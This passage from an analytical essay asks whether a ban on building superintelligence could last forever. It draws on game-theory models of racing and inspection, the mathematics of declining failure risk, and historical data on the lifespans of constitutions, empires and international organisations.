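The few months and Plan A's decade apply to very different starting points. A leading company today has a huge stock of chips and can use it openly until the last step, while a violator under a working ban would start with only what it had hidden. The objection is therefore strongest against a ban that arrives late, when hidden copies of existing AIs can already do most of the research.

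Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Inspectors can check whether somebody is training a new AI much more easily than whether an existing AI is doing forbidden research. The researchers wrote in 2025, when existing systems didn't obviously seem capable enough for that to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder the longer development continued before an agreement.

A laboratory could also work openly on research that looks permitted until it crosses the limit, and counting chips won't expose that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, including ways to find secret projects and to watch organisations that have declared high-risk work. These methods are proposed for a treaty that doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows how many breaches they would miss.

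Instead of relying on a treaty, states could threaten to sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) objects that this threat depends on seeing how far the rival has got, which is harder to observe reliably than the plan's supporters admit. A treaty that put inspectors inside data centres would at least reduce that problem.

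### Whether a government would want to cheat

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a country that secretly built superhuman AI would die along with everyone else. They say people who expect a country to cheat are picturing leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Such leaders might try it, they argue, but leaders who expected to lose control of the AI would not.

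In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad the danger has to look before a selfish government would rather pause than race. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that reaches superintelligence first, and safely, gets a payoff of 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by C. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

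Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence takes to build. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the model raises its chance of winning to 82%, and racing is worth about

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This falls below 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. So each state prefers to keep a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

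If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning and still faces most of the risk of catastrophe, so pausing is the better choice only if C is above about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, two states that are both pausing will keep pausing, and two that are both racing will keep racing. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust, because the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. Inspections are also most useful in this range, because each government can use them to confirm that its rival has stopped.

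A joint pause is harder when one state is stronger than the other. If the stronger state would have an 88% chance of winning when both act alike, it prefers to pause once C reaches about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because its best chance to catch up is while the stronger state pauses. Pausing becomes more attractive to both when the winner gains a smaller advantage, or when it is more uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence.

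Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, and that a stable moratorium may be closer than most people assume. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summit declarations and new safety institutes. All of these require a government to sacrifice much less than it would by giving up a lead.

A permanent ban is also a harder case than the temporary pause they model, because it removes each state's hope of winning safely later. If a government thought the ban was no better than losing the race safely, C would have to exceed about 5.7 before the government stopped wanting to race. If it valued the ban as much as an even chance of winning, the threshold would still be 1.6.

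The model leaves out detection, which could help a good deal. For a government that fears nothing from a catastrophe beyond losing the prize (C = 0), racing against an equal rival that pauses is worth about 0.69. If there were a 28% chance that others would stop its project and leave it with nothing, racing would be worth only 0.5, the same as joining a temporary pause. Monitoring can therefore change a government's mind without being nearly perfect, but keeping the missed share low requires much better monitoring than this.

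Roussel and colleagues also assume that two states agree on the danger and decide only once. They expect more players to make pausing harder, and note that politicians facing an election may not act in their country's long-term interest. Disagreement about the danger matters a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a leader who mistakenly believes the risk from racing is 5%. With that risk instead of 15%, the model requires a C of about 2.9 for a joint pause between equals.

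### Why deterrence can't remove all the risk

A threat works only through what a leader believes. Suppose a government thinks others would stop its project with probability c, that success is worth G, and that failure would cost it L in punishment. It gains by cheating if

(1 − c) × G > c × L

Any punishment worth more than a ninth of the prize is enough to deter a would-be cheater that expects to fail 90% of the time. If it expects to fail only 10% of the time, the punishment has to be worth more than nine times the prize. A leader can misjudge the odds, the punishment or the prize, or can cheat because of a false rumour that a rival has already started. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some leaders may misjudge the danger or act recklessly. They want the members of a ban to state clearly that they would use force, so that nobody tests them by mistake.

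Even if very few leaders are reckless, the risk that one will break the ban grows over time. If ten states could build the technology and each changes its leader once a decade, 100 leaders will be able to attempt it over a century. If one leader in 200 would try it whatever the threat, there is a 39% chance of at least one attempt. No threat can deter a laboratory that breaks the ban by accident, because its staff don't know they are breaking it.

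Rational governments may also cheat if inspections are scarce. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has a limited number of visits and the opponent can count them. In the simplest case, the game lasts two years, the inspector has one visit, and the opponent plans one violation. The opponent gains one unit if the violation succeeds and loses one if the inspector catches it.

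If an inspector with one visit in two years always came in the first year, the opponent could cheat freely in the second, so the timing has to be unpredictable. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should come in the first year with a probability of one in three, and the opponent should cheat that year with the same probability. If the inspector has used the visit by the second year, the opponent cheats without risk. Overall, the opponent cheats successfully 44% of the time. A punishment ten times as large reduces that to 15%.

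The inspector does better by committing to the random schedule in advance. Von Stengel finds that the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. A permanent ban would therefore need an inspection budget that never runs out. It would also need inspections that work, because in his model an inspector who comes at the right time always catches the violation. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games in which inspectors can miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

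False alarms could be a serious problem if governments use force to uphold a ban. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 large data centres and wrongly suspect 1% of them each year. They would raise ten false alarms a year, or about 200 for every real breach if the chance of a real breach is 5% a year. Governments couldn't bomb a data centre after every alarm, so they would have to investigate first, which would give a real violator more time.

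Deterrence works best on governments that expect to get caught, so those that still cheat are likely to be the ones best able to hide it. The remaining breaches can therefore be harder to stop. If deterrence cut the breach rate from 5% to 1% a year but the share of breaches missed rose from 10% to 40%, the yearly chance of irreversible failure would fall only from 0.5% to 0.4%.

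## How fast the yearly chance must fall for a ban to last forever

Deterrence and inspections can lower the yearly chance that a ban fails irreversibly, but if that chance then stays constant, the ban will still eventually fail. At 0.4% a year, for example, its half-life is about 173 years. A ban has a real chance of lasting forever only if its yearly chance of failure keeps falling, and does so fast enough.

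### The exact condition

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks how anything could survive forever, whether a civilisation or the data on a hard drive. He calls a series of yearly chances "survivable" if the resulting chance of surviving every year forever is above zero.

For a ban, let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be its annual failure probabilities. As long as none of them is 100%, the ban has a chance above zero of lasting forever if, and only if, the endless sum

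p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

comes to a finite number. An endless sum can do this. Somebody who eats half a cake, then a quarter, then an eighth, and goes on like that forever, never eats more than one cake.

If the yearly chances of failure add up to infinity, the chance that the ban lasts forever is zero. A ban with a chance p of failing in a given year survives that year with probability 1 − p, which is never more than e^(−p). The chance of surviving N years is therefore at most e^(−s), where s is the sum of the first N yearly chances, and e^(−s) goes to zero as s grows without limit.

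If the yearly chances of failure add up to a finite total, a ban has some chance of lasting forever. After enough years, the remaining chances add up to less than 50%. The chance of failing at some point after that can't exceed their sum, so a ban that gets that far is more likely than not to last forever. It also has some chance of getting that far, because it has to survive only a limited number of years, none of which is certain to end it.

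When the risk of failure is given as a hazard rate, a ban has a nonzero chance of lasting forever only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. If the cumulative hazard is H, that chance is e^(−H).

The average risk can fall towards zero without passing this test. Suppose a ban faces a crisis in year 10, year 100, year 1,000 and so on, with a 10% chance of failing in each crisis and no risk in between. The crises become rarer, but each one adds another 10% to the sum, so the ban is certain to fail eventually. It still has a 53% chance of surviving a million years. If each crisis were half as dangerous as the one before, the sum would be 20%, and the ban would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

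### Risks that shrink by a fixed percentage

Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of failing in its first year, and this chance shrinks by 10% every year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The yearly chances add up to the starting chance divided by the rate of decline, which is 1% / 10%, or 0.1. This gives the ban about a 90% chance of lasting forever. If the yearly chance shrinks by only 5% a year, the total is 0.2 and the ban has about an 82% chance of lasting forever. If it shrinks by 1% a year, the total is 1 and the ban has about a 37% chance of lasting forever.

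Eubanks describes such totals as "years at risk". A ban whose 1% yearly chance of failure shrinks by 10% a year faces as much risk over its endless future as it would in ten years at a constant 1%. If the chance shrinks by 5% a year, the figure is 20 years, and if it shrinks by 1% a year, the figure is 100.

If the yearly chance of failure falls by 1% a year, it takes about 69 years to halve. But the decline has to continue forever, and by year 1,000 the yearly chance would be about one in 2.3 million. With a decline of 10% a year, it would have to be even lower than that by year 100.

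If the yearly chance of failure starts at 1% and immediately begins shrinking by 5% a year, the ban has an 82% chance of lasting forever. A 50-year delay before the shrinking begins lowers that to about 50%.

### Slower declines

The risk can also fall in inverse proportion to the ban's age. One example is a hazard rate of 0.1/t, where t is the ban's age in years, starting at year 1. The rate is 10% a year at the start, 1% in year 10 and 0.1% in year 100. The ban has a 63% chance of reaching year 100 and a 25% chance of reaching year one million.

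This ban still fails eventually. Every time its age grows tenfold, the cumulative hazard rises by another 0.23, which cuts the survival probability by about a fifth. The age can grow tenfold without limit, so the survival probability tends to zero, though extremely slowly. The expected rate in the earlier gamma example falls in much the same way, which is why a ban in that example also fails eventually, even after we learn that it is probably sturdy.

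If the hazard rate is 0.1/t² instead, it also starts at 10% a year but drops to 0.1% by year 10 and 0.001% by year 100. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.1, so the ban has about a 90% chance of lasting forever. Nine-tenths of that hazard comes before year 10. Eubanks's version lowers the rate in yearly steps and gives about an 85% chance, because the full starting rate applies for the whole first year.

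Eubanks shows that a ban has some chance of lasting forever if its hazard rate is proportional to 1/t^p for any p greater than 1, not just p = 2. With a hazard rate of 0.1/t^1.1, for example, that chance is 37%.

| Path | Yearly risk in year 100 | Chance of reaching year 100 | Chance of reaching year 1,000,000 | Chance of lasting forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 1% | 1% | 37% | almost 0 | 0 |
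| 1%, shrinking by 1% a year | 0.37% | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| 1%, shrinking by 5% a year | 0.006% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1%, shrinking by 10% a year | 0.00003% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1/t | 0.1% | 63% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.1/t^1.1 | 0.06% | 69% | 47% | 37% |
| 0.1/t² | 0.001% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

A ban with a hazard rate of 0.1/t is certain to fail eventually, while one with a hazard rate of 0.1/t^1.1 has a 37% chance of lasting forever. Yet their chances of surviving the first century differ by only six percentage points, so nobody could tell from a single ban's first 100 years which rate it was following.

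The average lifetime of a ban is a poor guide to whether it can last forever. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of human extinction from AI, Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out that expected survival time can be infinite even when extinction is certain. Their example is a survival probability of 1/t. A ban on that path would have only a 1% chance of reaching year 100, but a tiny share of such bans would last so long that the average is infinite. The 0.1/t path also has an infinite average lifetime.

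### A floor under the risk

If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, the ban will eventually fail, but a low enough level can put that failure very far off. Growiec and Prettner note that with a small constant hazard m, the expected lifespan is 1/m, so a risk of one in a million a year gives an average of a million years.

Suppose a ban follows the path on which the yearly chance of failure shrinks by 10% a year, but also has a constant one-in-a-million yearly chance of failing for some other reason. Its survival probability is 90% after 1,000 years and 82% after 100,000, and falls to 33% only after a million. No government plans that far ahead, so the ban is effectively permanent. If the constant chance is 0.1% a year instead, the survival probability falls to 33% after 1,000 years.

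Eubanks uses hard drives to show how data can have a chance of lasting forever if the yearly chance of losing them falls fast enough. An owner starts with one drive that has an even chance of failing each year, adds another copy of the data on a new drive every year, and replaces any drive that breaks. The data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year, which becomes half as likely with each new copy. The data then have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. If each drive had a 10% yearly chance of failing, that chance would be 89%.

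This works only if the drives fail independently. Eubanks warns that if an event such as a giant comet hitting the planet has a constant yearly chance of destroying all the copies at once, eventual loss is certain, however many copies there are.

Having several independent ways to detect violations protects a ban, just as keeping copies on extra drives protects data. But a great-power war, or a new government in the state that pays for the inspectors, might disable them all in the same year.

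Extra drives help because only one copy has to survive, whereas a worldwide ban needs every state to refrain from building the technology. According to Eubanks, anything that can't copy itself has to predict dangers to survive, and must keep getting better at it forever. He describes a player who learns that every odd-numbered turn is safe and relies on this rule until turn 999, which is deadly. Inspectors who can find every large data centre may fail in the same way if somebody discovers how to train a superintelligence in a small one.

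### Existential security

Ord applies the same mathematics to humanity as a whole. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, irreversible collapse or inescapable dystopia. Humanity would reach what he calls **existential security** if existential risk became low and stayed low, so that the total risk over all future time was small.

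Ord compares the total risk to a budget that humanity can't renew and must spread over all future generations. He doesn't ask for zero risk, which he considers an impossible target.

If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time it has survived so far. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a 90.46% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. The calculation is the same as in the earlier example of a 1% risk that shrinks by 10% a year.

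When the risk falls by the same percentage each century rather than each year, it takes about 660 years to halve instead of less than seven. But Ord's example also starts with a much lower risk, since 1% a century is only about 0.01% a year. If a ban's yearly risk of failure started at that level, it would need to fall by only about 0.1% of its value each year for the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting forever. Most of the difficulty would lie in getting the risk that low.

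Ord thinks a lasting decline might not require ever greater effort. Better knowledge of the dangers, more patience and institutions that manage risk would protect later centuries as well as this one. Humanity might also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

The yearly existential risk doesn't have to keep falling forever if humanity's future has an end. Suppose the last stars will die in a trillion years and nobody can live beyond that. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would then add up to only about 1%.

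### A ban is only one part of the risk

Existential security concerns every danger to humanity's future, and a ban on superintelligence addresses only one. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation even if the ban held forever. The ban could also fail without a catastrophe, if the system somebody built turned out to be harmless or researchers had learned to make it safe by then. If a ban had a 63% chance of failing someday and one such failure in five was catastrophic, the existential risk from its failure would be about 13%.

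Humanity's total risk may also be more likely to stay finite than a ban's. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, separates "state hazard" from "step hazard". State hazard builds up for as long as a dangerous AI model exists. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

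Ord hopes that humanity might run out of dangerous inventions, which would limit the total risk if each invention brought a one-time risk when it arrived. If 20 dangerous technologies remained to be invented and each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe on arrival, the total risk would be about 18%, whether the inventions took 200 years or 20,000. The risk that a ban fails grows with time, because somebody could build the forbidden technology in any year. An end to other inventions might stop the technology from getting easier to build, but somebody could still build it.

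### Thorstad's objection to the time of perils

Ord's view depends on today's danger being temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for such a period, when a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If the civilisation survives, it becomes much safer.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who studies the value of reducing existential risk, doubts that humanity is in such a period. Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe both that it is very high and that lowering it is enormously valuable. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad shows that these beliefs are in tension. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity's expected future is worth only four times as much as one century. Halving this century's risk then adds the value of half a century, because later centuries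 remain just as dangerous.

Thorstad finds that that reduction is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. The table gives his values for an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% a century | Value if later risk is 0.01% a century |
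| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, makes the same point with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life follows, the person should do a lot to survive the weekend. If the danger lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

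A ban's chance of lasting depends on both how long the early, dangerous period is and how low the risk falls afterward. Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year for 50 years, and a 0.001% chance each year after that. It has about a 60% chance of surviving the first 50 years and the next 1,000. If the dangerous period lasts 200 years instead, the chance of surviving it and the next 1,000 years falls to about 13%. If the dangerous period lasts 50 years but the later risk is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 22%.

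### Reasons to doubt that risk will fall

Pessimists think existential risk is high because new technology has made humanity more destructive. Thorstad argues that future technology will be more powerful still, so by their reasoning the risk should rise. To expect it to fall, they need a reason to think people will soon control technology much better.

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad complains that they give few details about how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. One virtue Ord mentions is unity, since the government of a united world would care about everyone's safety, while a national government cares mainly about its own people's. But several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would look after at most 20 times as many people as theirs do. That is far less than the factor of 2,000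 by which the risk must fall to go from 20% per century to 0.01%.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because a government that cares 20 times as much about a danger might reduce it by a factor larger or smaller than 20. Thorstad's doubt about patience is harder to answer. Citizens' assemblies and official guardians for future generations can make governments somewhat more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. A permanent ban would need this patience from every generation, including those that have never seen the danger.

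Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In the model, as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A society that spends its resources in the best way therefore puts more and more into safety. Existential risk may rise for a while, but then falls exponentially towards zero.

Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, which fits climate change better than AI or engineered diseases. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids could send one towards Earth. And real governments don't spend resources in the best way, since every country would rather let others pay for global safety and politicians have to win the next election.

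Growiec and Prettner report that in a later model by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, humanity can avoid extinction only if the share of output it consumes shrinks towards zero fast enough. The equivalent for a ban would be a world willing to spend a growing share of its income on enforcing it.

Thorstad thinks settling other planets wouldn't reduce the risk enough either. It would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Settlements might also make a ban harder to enforce, since inspectors would have more places to watch.

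Thorstad concluded in a 2022 paper that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, but in the later version he says only that it is not well supported. The weaker conclusion fits his evidence better, because he shows that nobody has explained in detail how the risk would fall far enough, which doesn't prove that it won't.

He also slightly overstates the mathematical requirement. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that in most models, humanity can avoid certain extinction only if the risk declines exponentially or faster, and at a high enough rate. But a hazard rate of 0.1/t² falls more slowly than any exponential decline and still leaves a 90% chance of lasting survival. Any exponential decline also leaves a chance above zero, though the chance can be negligible if the decline is slow. For example, a 1% yearly risk that shrinks by 0.01% a year adds up to a total of 100, which leaves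 a survival chance of e^(−100), or practically zero.

### Shulman's case for low later risk

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war could learn to survive the resulting cold and crop failures. Factories that could make most things locally would help industry recover faster from a disaster, and settlements in space would limit the damage from any single disaster.

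Shulman's remaining reasons depend on AI. Safe AI systems could block dangerous ones, and automated police could enforce the same treaties for billions of years. He expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable state like this, and then stay there.

He considers it more than 50% likely that civilisation will become this secure, and objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires far more than 99% confidence that it won't. Suppose there is a 99% chance that later risk stays at 1% a century and a 1% chance that it drops to one in a million a century. Humanity would then last over 10,000 more centuries on average, and nearly all of that average comes from the 1% chance. Thorstad accepts that even a small probability of lasting safety can make reducing risk enormously valuable, but he wants positive arguments for that probability. He finds it unusual for a quantity to rise sharply,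 fall almost to nothing and stay there forever.

The average lifetime matters less for whether a ban survives. In the same example, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 centuries, however long the average is. Likewise, a small chance that a ban becomes permanently secure could make its average lifetime enormous while leaving it almost certain to fail.

Many of Shulman's reasons also apply only weakly to a ban on superintelligence. Protection against disease and nuclear winter would help people survive, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a forbidden AI. Cheap local production might even make it easier to manufacture chips in secret. Thorstad deliberately leaves open whether advanced AI could end the time of perils, while Shulman considers it an important part of how that period could end. A permanent ban couldn't be enforced with superintelligence, so its members would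 need to keep lowering the risk with human institutions and whatever weaker AI the ban allows.

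## Whether bans grow stronger or weaker with age

A ban can last forever only if its yearly chances of failure add up to a finite total, so those chances must keep falling as the ban gets older. The best-known technology bans are too few and too young to show whether this happens. But researchers have measured how the risk of collapse changes with age for constitutions, empires and states, and counted how often international organisations end. None of these is a technology ban, but most of their founders also hoped they would last.

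### Constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the constitutions of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 they counted, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. By their definition, a constitution ends when somebody suspends it or replaces it without following its own rules for amendment. Their method also uses data from constitutions still in force, since one that has lasted 30 years so far is evidence about how constitutions fare in their first 30 years.

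Half of all constitutions have ended by age 18, and only 19% reach 50. The average risk of ending is therefore about 3.8% a year up to age 18 and 3% a year from then until 50. The same paper also gives the share surviving to 50 as 25%, which would lower the later risk to about 2.1%. The risk falls unevenly, with peaks around ages 10 and 35, and constitutions don't seem to settle until they are almost 50.

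*Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins 2009) gives a simpler pattern from the three researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. The risk rises to 2.7% a year at age 15, then falls to about 2% by age 50. These figures look too low. At 2.7% a year or less, at least 59% of constitutions would still be in force after 19 years, but according to a summary of the book, only half last longer than that. The risk eventually falls in both versions, but at different ages and by different amounts.

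Even so, the hazard rate falls too slowly for any constitution to last forever. Elkins and colleagues model it with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard rate changes as a power of age. A falling Weibull hazard always falls more slowly than 1/age, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. A Weibull curve that matches the paper's figures for ages 18 and 50 gives a constitution a 5% to 11% chance of lasting a century, and at best about a 1 in 700 chance of lasting five centuries.

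Part of the decline in risk may come from fragile constitutions failing first, like the fragile bans in the earlier example, rather than from constitutions growing stronger with age. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. Suppose there are equal numbers of both kinds at the start, and each kind has a constant yearly risk that fits those figures. The average risk among the survivors then falls from about 2.4% a year to 1.2% over 50 years, because most of the hard-to-amend constitutions have failed by then.

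A ban would also need to be easy to amend, because a limit on computing power has to come down as algorithms improve. But that would make the limit easy to raise too. South Korea has completely rewritten its constitution several times by formal amendment, and the researchers' definition counts this as survival, but a ban would have failed if its members had amended it to allow superintelligence.

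Constitutions, like international bans, have no outside authority to enforce them. A constitution holds when enough people can recognise a violation and expect others to resist it too, and Elkins and colleagues argue that this gets easier with time, as people come to know the rules. However, a single government can usually end its own constitution, and the country can then write another.

### Empires and states

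Evidence on empires suggests that their risk of collapse doesn't change with age. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifespans of 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE follow an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant hazard rate produces. They lasted about 220 years on average.

In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the test with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, which implies about a 0.3% chance of ending each year. If that chance were constant, half of them should have lasted at least 207 years, and the actual median was 210. Ciliberti found no significant departure from a constant chance in a formal test, but he notes that this doesn't prove the chance was constant. The test was also easier to pass because he took the average lifespan from the same data.

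His explanation is that empires compete with rivals that keep adapting, so experience gives an old empire no lasting advantage. Experience could likewise give an old ban no lasting advantage if the people evading inspections learn as fast as the inspectors.

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. They applied survival analysis to 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may weaken because they damage their environment, become more complex and unequal, and let a few people extract most of the wealth, but they haven't shown which of these raised the risk.

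These results may differ less than they seem to. Suppose a state's risk rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% a year over its first 200 years and then stays there. About 82% of such states would reach their hundredth year, compared with 69% if the risk were constant and the average lifespan were the same. In a sample of 41 empires, that is a difference of about five empires, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 168, the difference is more than 20, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference between Ciliberti's result and Scheffer's.

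The definitions probably matter more. Ciliberti's data treat the Roman and Byzantine empires as one empire but count every Chinese dynasty separately. Scheffer's team used a database described in Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. It dates the end of a state by "rough, critical dates" at which its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. A historian who counts a major reform as the end of a state will find fewer very old states.

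Individual empires may also grow weaker with age even if the average risk of collapse stays constant. If some empires are sturdier than others, the average risk should fall as the weaker ones collapse. Something must offset that fall to keep the average constant, and ageing could do so.

Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically reached their greatest size and stayed there until they collapsed. A ban might likewise show no loss of members until shortly before somebody built the forbidden technology. Empires are a poor model for bans in most other ways, because they have land that others want to conquer and can shrink without ending.

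### International organisations

The closest comparison to a ban is an organisation that governments create by treaty. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 of the 561 such organisations founded since 1815 (39%) no longer existed in 2015. Organisations with many different kinds of members were more likely to survive.

She used proportional hazards analysis, which compares organisations of the same age to see which features protect them. This method can show that a broad membership helps at every age without establishing whether the risk rises or falls as organisations get older. Her results are therefore more useful for designing a ban than for predicting whether it would grow stronger with age.

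A worldwide AI ban would have a large and varied membership, which should help its secretariat survive. But each member able to build the technology could also violate the ban, so a membership that helps the organisation last won't necessarily keep its rules effective.

Her follow-up article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of their dissolution. That is a problem for a permanent ban, because a war or an economic collapse can come in any year, however experienced the inspectors are. Size seems to offer some protection. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations dissolve much less often than minor ones, although 21 major ones have dissolved since 1815.

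| Institution | Sample | Risk as it ages | Main difference from a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | 792, from 1789 to 2006 | Falls overall, after early peaks | One government can end it |
| Empires (Arbesman) | 41, from 3000 BCE to 600 CE | Constant | Rivals can conquer it |
| Empires (Ciliberti) | 168, over 5,000 years | Constant | Rivals can conquer it |
| States (Scheffer and colleagues) | 324, premodern | Rises for two centuries, then levels off | It governs a territory |
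| International organisations (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | 561, since 1815 | Unsettled | It can survive while members break its rules |

None of this is evidence that the risk of failure falls fast enough for a ban to be permanent. These studies measure the end of an institution rather than the first irreversible violation of a rule, so they can't settle the question for bans. Still, given these results, anyone who expects the risk to keep shrinking needs to explain why it would.

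### Why a ban might become safer

Inspectors learn from experience which suppliers a secret project needs and which excuses to distrust. One embarrassing failure can permanently improve their methods, as the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's hidden nuclear programme did. Compliance can also become a habit. Officials who have spent their whole careers under a ban may never think of breaking it, and an engineer asked to work on a forbidden project will know that it is forbidden.

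The industry that wants the technology may also disappear. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government ordered a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country. Once the reactors are gone, few companies or workers are left to push for nuclear power to return.

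An AI ban would remove less of its opposition, because under the MIRI draft the companies best able to build a more powerful system would still have customers, engineers and hardware, and a reason to lobby for a higher limit.

Practical know-how can disappear too. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that part of what a bomb designer knows has never been written down. Designers learn it by working with older designers and seeing which of their own predictions turn out wrong. If design work stopped for a generation and the last experienced designers died, a government that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

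History gives them some support. Britain sent scientists to work on the American bomb during the Second World War, but after deciding in 1947 to build its own, it still needed more than five years to reach its first test, compared with about three for the American project.

There is also evidence against the idea that a ban grows stronger as people with experience of the technology retire or die. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from published information. They produced a credible design in about three years. They didn't have to build it, so the experiment didn't test the skills needed to make the parts.

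Lost know-how would probably protect an AI ban less than it would protect nuclear disarmament. Running a huge training project takes practical skills that engineers may not write down, and those skills could fade within a couple of decades. But much of the other knowledge is in published papers and code, which anyone can copy exactly. If a copy of an existing model survived, no expert would have to rebuild it, and new engineers might even learn from it.

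Most of these changes also have a limit. An industry can disappear only once, and inspectors who already catch 99% of violations have little room to improve. Suppose experience, habit and lost skills together cut a ban's risk of failing from 1% a year to 0.1% over 40 years. If the risk then stayed at 0.1%, the ban would still fail eventually.

### Why a ban might become harder to keep

Technical progress makes a banned technology easier to build. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If governments made computer hardware 11 times as expensive, progress at that pace would cancel the increase in seven to ten years.

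He put the cost of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on a training run, at around $1 million in 2023. If that cost halved every two and a half years, it would fall to about $1,000 after 25 years. A rule that once concerned a few hundred companies and governments would then apply to anyone with some savings.

Better algorithms could have an even larger effect. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of roughly 10,000 in ten years. A ban on research would slow this progress, but even at a tenth of the pace, the computing needed would fall about a hundredfold in 50 years.

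Barnett expects algorithms to be harder to control than hardware, because much of the progress comes from small experiments and freely shared papers. Stopping that progress would mean monitoring what ordinary researchers write to each other.

As a technology gets cheaper, more states, companies and groups can afford to break a ban on it. In the earlier example, ten states each had a 0.1% chance of breaking the ban each year, so the ban had about a 1% annual chance of failing. If 100 states, companies or groups each had that same 0.1% chance, the ban's annual chance of failing would be 9.5%.

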